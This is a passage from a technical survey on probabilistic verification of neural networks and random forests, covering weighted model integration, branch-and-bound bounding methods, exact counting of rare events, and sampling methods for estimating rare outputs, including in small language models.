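A WMI formula combines Boolean variables with linear inequalities over real variables, such as x + y ≤ 1. A truth assignment gives a truth value to every Boolean variable and every inequality. Some assignments are inconsistent. For example, the formula (x < 0) ∨ (x > 1) is true if both inequalities are true, but no number satisfies both. The inequalities in a consistent assignment define a polytope, a convex region with flat sides.

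The calculation has three steps:

1. List the consistent truth assignments that make the formula true.
2. For each one, integrate the weight function over its polytope.
3. Add the results.

In symbols,

WMI(φ, w) = Σ ∫ w(x) dx,

where the sum runs over these assignments and each integral over the corresponding polytope. If the formula has no real variables, there is nothing to integrate and WMI becomes ordinary weighted model counting.

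Morettin and colleagues illustrate the definition with one Boolean variable A and two real variables x and y between 0 and 1. The formula requires x + y ≤ 1 whenever A is true. The weight is the product of two factors. The first factor is x if x + y ≤ 1, and 1 otherwise. The second is 1 if A is true, and y otherwise.

| A | x + y ≤ 1 | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | x | 1/6 |
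| false | true | xy | 1/24 |
| false | false | y | 1/3 |

The fourth combination, A true and x + y > 1, violates the formula. The total is 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/3 = 13/24. The weights don't integrate to 1, so a probability is a ratio of two such totals. The probability that A is true is (1/6) / (13/24) = 4/13, or about 0.31.

### Encoding ReLU networks and forests

Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the language of WMI, a unit with weighted sum h and output z becomes

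h = w·x + b, and z = h if h > 0, and z = 0 if h ≤ 0.

This encoding is exact and doesn't require rounding the weights. Once every inequality h > 0 has a truth value, the network is a linear function of its inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units, a = ReLU(x − y) and b = ReLU(x + y − 1). It outputs 1 when its score, a + b, is at least 1/2. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of a region is its area.

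| Active units | Score | Condition for output 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2x − 1 | x ≥ 3/4 | 3/16 |
| only a | x − y | x − y ≥ 1/2 | 1/16 |
| only b | x + y − 1 | x + y ≥ 3/2 | 1/16 |
| neither | 0 | impossible | 0 |

The probability of output 1 is 5/16 = 0.3125. If x instead has density 2x, which makes high values more common, the regions stay the same and only the integrals change. They become 1/3, 3/32 and 3/32, which sum to 25/48, so the probability rises to about 0.52.

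Convolutions and pooling layers also have exact encodings. A sigmoid does not, because it is curved, but a classifier's final sigmoid is usually not a problem. Morettin and colleagues leave it out and state the property in terms of the score before the sigmoid.

The encoder turns a decision tree into nested if-then-else conditions, with one output value at each leaf. For a random forest, it adds a condition that combines the trees' outputs, such as a majority vote. Suppose three one-question trees vote 1 if x ≥ 0.5, y ≥ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.7, respectively. Three consistent assignments give a majority for 1, with probabilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1, so the forest outputs 1 with probability 0.4. A fourth assignment, in which only the second and third trees vote 1, is inconsistent because x cannot be both at least 0.7 and less than 0.5. A Boolean encoding needs an extra clause to exclude this case, whereas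 a WMI solver excludes it by arithmetic.

Networks and forests share one language, so a single formula can contain both, as a comparison between the two requires.

### The number of regions and the cost of each integral

The first difficulty with WMI is the number of regions. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, and listing the consistent ones is at least as hard as model counting.

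When a network has few inputs, most combinations of active and inactive units cannot occur. Eight planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 93 regions, so a first layer of eight units with three inputs produces at most 93 of the 2^8 = 256 combinations. A second layer of eight units can divide each region into at most 93 pieces, which gives the network at most 8,649 regions instead of 2^16 = 65,536. This reduction disappears when a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, as with 32 units applied to a 784-pixel image.

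The second difficulty is integrating over each region. Computing the exact volume of a polytope is NP-hard, and Morettin and colleagues note that approximating it with guaranteed error bounds is also NP-hard. The problem is hard because of the number of dimensions, and integrating a polynomial over a polytope becomes tractable if the dimension is bounded (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*). Some restricted kinds of WMI problem are tractable as a whole, but according to Morettin and colleagues, these don't include the formulas that come from trained classifiers.

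A query about a pair of inputs uses two copies of the classifier's formula, which can double the number of real variables and square the number of regions.

### Densities that can be integrated exactly

Most exact solvers require the density to be a piecewise polynomial, because sums and products of polynomials are polynomials and their integrals over polytopes have exact formulas. The density estimation trees from an earlier section are the simplest case, since their density is constant at each leaf. Probabilistic circuits also qualify if the distributions at their inputs are piecewise polynomials.

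A Gaussian density has no such formula on a general polytope. An analyst can approximate it as closely as desired with a piecewise polynomial, but the answer is then exact only for the polynomial. A higher degree gives a closer fit, and integration time grows only polynomially with the degree. Morettin and colleagues therefore consider a few high-degree pieces sometimes preferable to many low-degree ones. The polynomial must also never be negative, which Kurscheidt and colleagues ensure by using sums of squared polynomials with positive coefficients.

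### Compiling an integral

The circuits from the section on compilation don't carry over directly to real-valued inputs. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and a formula requires x ≤ 0.5 and x ≤ 0.7. If a compiler treats the inequalities as two separate Boolean variables, their AND gate looks decomposable, and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The correct probability is 0.5, because both inequalities depend on the same x. Kurscheidt and colleagues state that no known circuit language for formulas with linear inequalities has the structure needed to guarantee fast integration.

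Researchers have combined compilation with WMI in less direct ways. Extended algebraic decision diagrams can test inequalities as well as Boolean variables and have polynomials at their leaves. They store a complicated weight function compactly, but the solver must still integrate over the regions. In 2019 Dos Martires, Dries and De Raedt used knowledge compilation for both exact and approximate WMI. Their approximate solver, Sampo, draws random points and rejects those outside the region. Kurscheidt and colleagues expect its accuracy to fall quickly as the number of dimensions grows. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) computes the probability that a circuit outputs true by passing messages through a decision diagram, and uses WMI to extend this probability to real variables.

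Kurscheidt and colleagues compile the integral itself. If the density is a polynomial, its integral over a fixed region is a weighted sum of its coefficients. For the small network and a density of the form p + qx + ry, the probability of output 1 is

(5/16)p + (25/96)q + (5/32)r.

The three fractions are the integrals of 1, x and y over the inputs with output 1. After computing them once, the analyst can answer the query for any density of this form with three multiplications. The uniform density (p = 1) gives 5/16, and the density 2x (q = 2) gives 25/48.

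Their integrator, GASP!, runs on a graphics processor (GPU). An existing solver, SAE4WMI, first splits the formula into polytopes. GASP! then cuts each polytope into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. It evaluates the polynomial at a fixed set of points in each simplex and takes a weighted sum of the values. With the right points and weights, this sum is the exact integral of any polynomial up to a chosen degree. For a linear density on a triangle, the centroid is the only point needed. In the small network's region where only a is active, the triangle with output 1 has area 1/16 and its centroid at x = 3/4. The integral of 2x is therefore 1/16 × 1.5 = 3/32, as above.

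On 270 standard WMI problems, GASP! was faster than the exact integrator LattE in 263 cases, sometimes by a factor of ten to a hundred. Reusing a compiled integral saves even more time. For a degree-12 polynomial in ten dimensions, GASP! computed the integrals for 10,000 sets of coefficients in less than ten seconds, while random sampling on a GPU took up to an hour. GASP! speeds up only the integration, and SAE4WMI still has to list the regions. Kurscheidt and colleagues built the integrator for networks that must obey constraints, such as never predicting that a pedestrian walks through a building, and left verifying classifiers to future work.

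### An accurate classifier that breaks a simple rule

Morettin and colleagues used WMI to examine the income classifier from an earlier section at several stages of its training. The classifier is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of eight units, and it uses weekly working hours, hourly wage and years of experience to predict whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year. They trained one version on synthetic data in which women receive lower hourly wages and another on data without this bias. Both versions were about 90% accurate.

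The network trained on unbiased data failed a basic check. Income rises with each of the three features, so raising one while holding the other two fixed should raise the score. The network violated this rule for one feature in 20% of the input volume. (The feature is hourly wage according to the text, but weekly hours according to the caption of the results figure.) The rule as written requires the score to increase strictly, and ReLU networks can have flat regions, so the score may be constant rather than decreasing in part of the 20%. A lower score also doesn't necessarily change the decision.

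The version trained on biased data learned the rule correctly for all three features. It was also more robust to exaggerated experience, simulated by adding up to 15 years at random. But its demographic parity ratio fell sharply as its accuracy improved, even though sex was not an input. Accuracy on test data would not have revealed the broken rule or the discrimination. All these probabilities are exact for the chosen distributions, and the classifier is small enough that an ordinary exact WMI solver could compute them repeatedly during training.

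### How quickly the exact method slows down

Morettin and colleagues built a verifier that adds two techniques to the exact solver so that they could test larger classifiers. The first, bound propagation, calculates the range of each unit's weighted sum over the inputs being considered. If the sum is always positive or always negative there, the unit behaves linearly and the verifier removes its condition from the formula. The second technique splits the problem into at most 16 parts and solves them one by one. When checking whether a probability exceeds a threshold, the verifier can stop as soon as the probabilities of the solved parts add up to more than the threshold.

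The experiments used a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, and a forest of 20 trees. For each of 100 test points, the verifier had to determine whether the probability that the label changes within a distance ε is more than 10%. The table gives the average time per point.

| ε | Network, no propagation | Network, with propagation | Forest, no propagation | Forest, with propagation |
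|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 s | 0.35 s | 0.88 s | 0.17 s |
| 0.05 | 84 s | 10 s | 32 s | 0.29 s |
| 0.1 | 276 s | 71 s | 230 s | 1.4 s |

For the network, bound propagation helps most when the neighbourhood is small, because fewer units can switch between active and inactive. For the forest, the speed-up grows with the size of the neighbourhood, from a factor of about 5 at ε = 0.01 to about 170 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the computation for the network took about 100 seconds for points whose label never changes. For the 12 points above the 10% threshold, it took 5,067 seconds on average. Splitting the problem and starting with the most promising parts reduced the average to 2,744 seconds.

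These times are long for a classifier with only three inputs. Sampling ten thousand random neighbours would estimate a probability near 10% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points in far less time. The exact method is therefore hard to justify here unless the probability is very close to the threshold or the analyst needs certainty. By the argument above, a network with 96 hidden units and three inputs can have up to about 1.7 × 10^11 regions, which makes enumerating every region infeasible for much larger networks.

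### Bounds from boxes

Checking whether a probability exceeds a threshold does not require its exact value. Branch and bound divides the problem into parts, bounds each part, and splits those it cannot decide. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies this approach in an algorithm called PV, which divides the input space into boxes, as the method of Li and colleagues from the first section does.

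For each box, PV computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's score for every input in the box, then checks whether the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. It processes many boxes at once on a GPU.

Whether a box can be decided depends on how tight the computed ranges are. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, computes the range of each unit separately. In the small network, on the square with x between 0.75 and 1 and y between 0.25 and 0.5, unit a lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and unit b between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic shows only that the score is at least 0.25. Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. Both units are active in this square, so the score is (x − y) + (x + y − 1) = 2x − 1, which is at least 0.5, and the square is decided. If a unit can be active or inactive within a box, the method encloses its output between two straight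 lines, which makes the range wider than necessary.

The table shows the first steps for uniform inputs. The exact probability is 0.3125. Points exactly on the threshold have probability zero, so they don't affect the result.

| Boxes | Certainly 1 | Certainly 0 | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Four squares of side 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Right half in squares of side 1/4, interval arithmetic | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.5 |
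| The same squares, linear bounds | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The gap never closes, because the boundary between the two labels is partly diagonal and boxes can't follow it exactly, but it can be made as small as the analyst likes. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV's bounds are always valid and that, under mild conditions, PV eventually settles any question in which the computed quantity doesn't exactly equal the threshold.

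The probability of a box is easy to compute for many distributions, including independent features with known cumulative distributions, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks. If the features follow a correlated Gaussian distribution, PV starts from independent Gaussian inputs and adds a linear layer to the network to produce the correlations.

Bounds on several probabilities can be combined. Suppose a hiring network accepts between 20% and 22% of a disadvantaged group and between 24% and 26% of everyone else. The parity ratio then lies between 0.20 / 0.26 ≈ 0.77 and 0.22 / 0.24 ≈ 0.92. A common rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so these bounds don't show whether the network complies, and PV continues splitting until the interval lies entirely on one side of 0.8.

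In less than a minute, PV solved fairness problems that FairSquare, an earlier verifier that also uses boxes, could not solve in 15 minutes. On robustness problems for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for another verifier, SpaceScanner.

Boetius and colleagues also tested PV on #DNN-Verification, the counting problem that Marzari and colleagues proved #P-complete in 2023. Their paper treats it as the special case of computing a single probability under uniformly distributed inputs, so the "count" of unsafe inputs is their share of the input volume. If output 1 of the small network were unsafe, that share would be 5/16. Marzari and co-authors later developed two solvers for this problem: ProVe_SLR, which computes the exact share by branch and bound, and ε-ProVe, which returns an interval that contains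 the share with a chosen probability. Boetius and colleagues report that PV compared favourably with both, although its bounds hold with certainty.

### Splitting on the units instead

Splitting boxes becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Halving every side of a box once produces 32 boxes for five inputs but 2^784 for a 28 by 28 image. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on whether a hidden unit is active. In the small network, splitting first on a and then on b gives the four regions from the WMI table. The score is linear in each region, so the gap closes completely after three splits. If run to the end, this method lists the same regions as WMI. It saves work because it can stop once the bounds lie on one side of the threshold.

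In each branch, BaB-prob uses linear bound propagation to find linear lower and upper bounds on the score and on each unit it has split on. The probability that all the linear conditions hold gives a lower or an upper bound for the branch. Adding these bounds over all branches gives bounds for the whole network, and BaB-prob then splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the bounds are valid and that the method always finishes for ReLU networks.

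The next unit to split can be chosen in two ways. One is to finish each layer before moving to the next. All earlier units are then linear, so the condition for the new unit is exact. The other is to choose the unit whose split is expected to improve the bounds most. This works better for convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of units in a layer.

The image experiments add a small amount of Gaussian noise to 30 correctly classified images per network. With 99.7% probability, the noise's total size is at most 0.02 for MNIST digits and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The verifier has 120 seconds to determine whether, with at least 95% probability, the correct class scores higher than one randomly chosen wrong class. PROVEN, an earlier method, computes linear bounds without splitting. The table shows the share of problems that each method solved.

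| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, by improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 256 units | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
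| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |

The average time for the ordered version, with each failure counted as the full time limit, ranged from 0.25 seconds in the first row to 108 seconds for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network. The last row comes from a separate set of benchmarks, where PV also did better on networks with four inputs. Splitting boxes therefore seems better when there are a handful of inputs, and splitting units when there are hundreds. The figures for images may understate PV's performance somewhat, because Wang and Tsiotras let it process only four boxes at a time.

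These networks are far larger than any that anyone has compiled exactly. The largest fully connected ones have 10,240 hidden units, whereas the largest binarized network in the section on compilation had 200. But the question is much easier, because it covers only slight noise around a single image and requires only comparing the probability with 95%, not computing it exactly.

### Which bounds are certain

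Each BaB-prob branch is a polytope, and its probability is harder to compute than that of a box. For Gaussian noise in hundreds of dimensions, exact computation takes too long, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each branch's probability from 100,000 random samples. The method is deterministic in theory, but the reported results are statistical, with a calculated confidence above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the solved cases.

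With a statistical guarantee, BaB-prob loses much of its advantage over plain sampling. Suppose an analyst runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image and 96% keep the correct order of the two classes. If the true probability were only 95%, this result would be more than 14 standard errors above the expected value. Plain sampling can therefore establish with very high confidence that the probability exceeds 95%. It requires no splitting and works for any network. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to obtain the reference answers for their smallest networks.

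| Method | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact WMI with polynomial densities | one number | certain |
| PV | lower and upper bound | certain |
| ProVe_SLR | one number, for uniform inputs | certain |
| PROVEN | bounds that it cannot tighten | certain |
| ε-ProVe | interval | statistical |
| BaB-prob with exact branch probabilities | lower and upper bound | certain |
| BaB-prob as tested | yes or no for a threshold | statistical |

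"Certain" here means certain under exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues note that a program must also account for floating-point errors when it computes the probabilities of the boxes, which theirs does not do. BaB-prob also needs a bounded set of inputs. In their smallest tests, Wang and Tsiotras truncated the Gaussian noise to the region containing 99.7% of its probability. The answer for the original noise could therefore differ by up to 0.3 percentage points.

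### Bounds on the whole output distribution

Sometimes the analyst wants the distribution of the score instead of its probability of passing one threshold. For the small network with uniform inputs, adding up the regions for an arbitrary threshold t between 0 and 1 gives

P(score > t) = (1 − t)(3 − t) / 4.

At t = 0.5 this is 0.3125, as before. At t = 0 it is 0.75, because both units are inactive for a quarter of the inputs.

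For larger networks, a single division into boxes gives bounds for every threshold. If each box has a guaranteed range for the score, the probability of a score above t is at least the total probability of the boxes whose range lies entirely above t, and at most the total probability of the boxes whose range reaches above t. The ranges don't depend on t, so for a new threshold the analyst only needs to change which boxes to add up.

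Computing each unit's distribution separately and combining them as if the units were independent avoids the boxes, but the result is neither exact nor a bound, because the units in a layer share their inputs. Wang and Tsiotras point out that a 2023 method by Pilipovsky and colleagues makes this independence assumption. In the small network, treating a and b as independent gives a probability of 0.289 for a score above 0.5, instead of 0.3125.

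Bounds from boxes are always valid, but they can be very loose for extreme scores. In the small network, the exact probability of a score above 0.99 is 0.005. The squares in the last row of the earlier table only bound this probability between 0 and 0.25, whereas they bound the probability of a score above 0.5 between 0.25 and 0.5.

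## Can very small probabilities be bounded exactly?

Suppose an analyst runs a classifier on n random inputs and never observes the event of interest. If the event has probability p, the chance of never observing it is (1 − p)^n. This chance is about e^(−3), or 5%, at p = 3/n, and it is smaller for any larger p. The analyst can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

With 95% confidence, a bound of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion random runs in which the event never occurs, or 50 minutes for a network that classifies a million inputs per second. A bound of 10⁻²⁰ takes almost ten million years at the same speed. Reducing the chance of a wrong bound from 5% to one in a billion raises the bound after n such runs from 3/n to about 21/n. The same bound therefore takes only seven times as many runs, though no number of random runs makes it certain.

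### A rare event that is easy to count

Take a binarized neuron with 100 inputs that fires when at least 95 of them are on, and let each input be on with probability 1/2. The neuron fires when at most five inputs are off, so the number of inputs on which it fires is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 + 75,287,520 = 79,375,496.

There are C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,5) = 79,375,496 ways to set 100 binary inputs so that at most five are off. Dividing by the 2^100 possible settings gives a probability of about 6.3 × 10⁻²³. At a million random settings per second, it would take about 500 million years on average to find the first such case.

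A decision diagram gives the same number in one pass. The grid from the section on compiling whole networks has k × (n − k + 1) tests, which is 95 × 6 = 570 here. If each input is on with probability 0.1 instead, the neuron fires with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸, and the diagram still needs only those 570 tests. With inputs on with probability 0.5, a neuron that needs 50 of its 100 inputs fires with probability 0.54, but its diagram has 50 × 51 = 2,550 tests, so the more common event takes more computation here.

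How much computation exact counting takes depends on the structure of the formula, not on how rare the event is. If a network's neurons are too interdependent for the network to be compiled, a probability of one half is as infeasible to compute exactly as one of 10⁻²³.

Hashing-based counters also keep their relative error guarantee however small the probability is. They need fewer random constraints when there are fewer models. About 20 constraints reduce the neuron's 79 million models to around 75, while the neuron with threshold 50 needs about 93 constraints. The difficulty is in the calls to the satisfiability solver, each of which can take exponential time.

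### Telling zero from almost zero

No method can quickly estimate the probability to within a fixed factor for every classifier, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Such an estimate has to be zero when the event is impossible and positive when it is possible. Any CNF can be turned into a two-layer binarized network, as in the section on encoding. With fair inputs, the network outputs 1 with probability 0 if the CNF has no model. If the CNF has 100 variables and at least one model, the probability is at least 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A fast estimator that was within a fixed factor for every network would therefore decide whether any CNF has a model, which is an NP-complete problem, so the approximation problem is NP-hard.

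The argument applies to thresholds that shrink as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed threshold of 10⁻⁹, three billion random runs are enough at 95% confidence, however many inputs the classifier has. An analyst who needs certainty, or a much smaller threshold, has to use the classifier's structure.

### Bounds from an unfinished count

A search that runs out of time still gives sound lower and upper bounds, L and L + u. Here L is the total probability of the branches where the search has proved that the event occurs, and u is the total probability of the unresolved branches. If u is 10⁻³, the upper bound is at least 10⁻³, even if the event is impossible. To certify a probability below 10⁻⁹, the search must rule out the event on more than 99.9999999% of the input distribution.

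Bounding a very small probability exactly is sometimes easy. For the neuron with threshold 95, a branch is finished as soon as six inputs are off, because the neuron can then no longer fire. The table shows the probability left unresolved if the search reads the inputs in order and stops early. The neuron is not certain to fire on any branch until 95 inputs are on, so L is still zero and the upper bound is the unresolved probability.

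| Inputs read | Unresolved branches | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 638 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 21,700 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 174,437 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 40 | 760,099 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 2,369,936 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 60 | 5,985,198 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹² |

The bound falls below 10⁻⁹ after 52 inputs. A search that merges branches with the same number of inputs off tracks at most six groups at each step, so stopping early saves little work. In a network where branches can't be merged, it may still be feasible to search a few million of them, and the bound may be good enough long before the count is complete.

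With real-valued inputs, part of the distribution can lie outside the region that the solver examines. Wang and Tsiotras, for example, cut off 0.3% of the noise in their smallest tests, so any upper bound for the original noise would be at least 0.003. For a single Gaussian input, the region has to extend about 6.1 standard deviations on either side of the mean before the probability outside it falls below 10⁻⁹.

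The analyst can also get bounds by simplifying the formula instead of stopping the search. Removing clauses can only add models, so a circuit for the remaining clauses gives an upper bound. Adding clauses gives a lower bound because it can only remove models. For example, an event might require five hidden neurons to fire at once, with a circuit for all five that is too large. If one of them is the neuron with threshold 95, its diagram alone bounds the event's probability above by 6.3 × 10⁻²³, whatever the other four compute. If two of the five read separate inputs and each fire with probability 10⁻⁵, they give an upper bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

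Adding upper bounds for the separate ways a classifier can fail gives an upper bound on its total failure probability. If a digit classifier confuses a 7 with each of the nine other digits with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰, it misclassifies a 7 with probability at most 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. This approach fails when an event is rare only because it combines many common conditions. If each condition holds half the time, the circuit must include 30 of them to bring the probability below 10⁻⁹, even if they are independent.

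Lower bounds are much easier to obtain, since a single model (an input assignment for which the event occurs) proves that the probability is positive. But listing models one at a time raises the bound slowly. A million models over 100 fair binary inputs have a total probability of only 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Anytime counters, such as the one by Dierckx and colleagues that lists models up to a budget, therefore give narrow intervals only when a manageable number of assignments has most of the weight.

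Some realistic distributions put almost all their probability on few enough inputs to check one by one. Suppose a fault flips each of 100 input bits independently with probability 1 in 2,000. Exactly 79,375,496 inputs differ from the correct one in at most five bits, and a program can check them all in about 80 seconds at a million per second. All other inputs together have probability 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. If the classifier gives the right label on every input checked, its error probability is at most 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ with certainty. The method needs no formula and works on any classifier with this input distribution. The same number of random samples with no errors would give a bound of 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, and only with 95% confidence.

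### Importance sampling and the regions it misses

When none of these methods finishes, one alternative is to estimate the probability by importance sampling. This method draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the event more common than it is under P. Each sampled input x counts as P(x)/Q(x) if the event occurs and as 0 otherwise. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability under P, provided that Q can produce every input on which the event occurs.

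For the neuron with threshold 95, let Q turn each input on with probability 0.95. The neuron then fires in 62% of draws. A draw in which it fires with exactly five inputs off gets weight 3.3 × 10⁻²², and firing draws with fewer inputs off get smaller weights. We can calculate from the exact count that 10,000 draws estimate the target probability, 6.3 × 10⁻²³, with a relative standard error of about 2%.

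This works so well because we know where the event occurs. Bai, Huang and colleagues study how to choose Q when the event has a more complicated shape, as does a related paper by some of the same researchers. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) define an estimator as having an efficiency certificate if the number of samples it needs for a given relative error and confidence grows only polynomially in log(1/p). For Gaussian inputs, they obtain this certificate using dominant points, each of which is the most likely place for the event to occur within one part of the input space. Q must be a mixture of Gaussians centred on all of these points.

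Importance sampling can badly underestimate a small probability if it misses part of the event. Arief and colleagues analyse a standard Gaussian variable X and an event with two parts, X ≥ γ and X ≤ −kγ, using a sampling distribution Q centred on γ. With γ = 6 and k = 0.8, the first part has probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ and the second 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. A draw from Q lands in the second part with probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, so in practice none will. The estimate is therefore near 10⁻⁹, about 800 times too low. The samples vary little, so the calculated error looks small even though the estimate is far too low.

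*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) finds the dominant points of a known ReLU network or random forest. The method searches for the most likely input on which the event occurs, excludes the half-space that this point covers, and repeats until no inputs in the event remain. Each search is a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These programs are NP-hard in general, so this method too can be infeasible for large networks. Its guarantee describes how the error grows as the event becomes rarer, but does not give an upper bound for a particular network.

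Arief and colleagues treat the system as a black box. They label a first batch of samples, train a neural network to mark out a region that contains the whole event, and estimate the probability of that region by importance sampling. Because the region may be larger than the event, the expected estimate is at least the true probability. The certificate is correspondingly weaker, guaranteeing only with a chosen confidence that the estimate is at most a fraction ε below the true probability.

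The region is guaranteed to contain the event if the event is monotone, meaning that moving any input further from the origin never stops the event from occurring. The neuron with threshold 95 is similar, since turning on more inputs never stops it firing. Monotonicity needs to be checked for a trained network, as the income classifier in the previous section broke a similar rule on 20% of its input volume.

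The first test is a two-dimensional event with two dominant points, at several levels of rarity. Its probability is 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ at the least rare level. The reference values come from importance sampling with full knowledge of the event. With 30,000 samples, the upper and lower estimates always enclosed the reference. The cross-entropy method, a standard way of searching for a good Q, found only one of the two dominant points. Its estimates were 50% too low, although its reported relative error was below 1% at the less rare levels.

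The second test simulates a car following a human driver, who takes 15 Gaussian random actions over 60 seconds. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 simulations, or about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months. They had no reference value for this test, so the evidence is weaker than in the first.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

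Multilevel splitting avoids having to choose Q. It needs a score that measures how close an input is to causing the event, such as the difference between the score of the best wrong class and that of the correct class. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use it as follows:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and keep the 10% with the highest scores.
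2. Copy these inputs until the set has its original size.
3. Change each copy by many small random moves, rejecting any that take its score below the current level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the event, then multiply the shares that survived.

Estimating a probability of 6.3 × 10⁻²³ would take 22 factors of 0.1 and a last factor of 0.63. Webb and colleagues use 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per level in their main test. With those values, the estimate would take about 220 million runs of the classifier, while plain sampling would need about 10²² runs for a single hit.

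Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed the eight properties with the rarest violations, and it took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds. The two methods' estimates agreed closely for the more common violations. For the eight rarest, the verifier confirms that violations exist, but nobody had reference values for their probabilities.

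On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting gave estimates that agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. The exact methods in earlier sections cannot handle networks nearly this large.

If the event is impossible, the levels never reach it, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and return zero. A zero therefore means that the final estimate would have been below the minimum. The true probability could still be above it, because the random moves may have failed to find a separate region in which violations occur. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can miss regions in this way, as importance sampling can.

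### Rare outputs of language models

A language model that always outputs its highest-scoring next token is also a classifier, whose possible labels are the tokens (words and word fragments) in its vocabulary. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, output a particular rare token.

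The experiments used three models, with one, two and four layers, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, in which every token is independent of the others. Reference values came from running each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) per distribution. The targets were up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method was allowed about 65,536 model runs. With this budget, plain sampling would produce even the most likely targets less than once each on average.

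Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that increase the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs, without needing to find one that triggers the target. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The calculation would be valid if the two parts were independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

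The table shows the average loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the reference value and q the estimate. A perfect estimate has loss 0. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The table uses the best constant guess in place of plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
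| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the advantage on the largest model, presumably because combinations of tokens matter more there. These losses make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the reference values of other tokens, which an analyst would not have for a new model.

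*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticizes this step and proposes a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. On the same benchmark without rescaling, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because no sampled input triggered them. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

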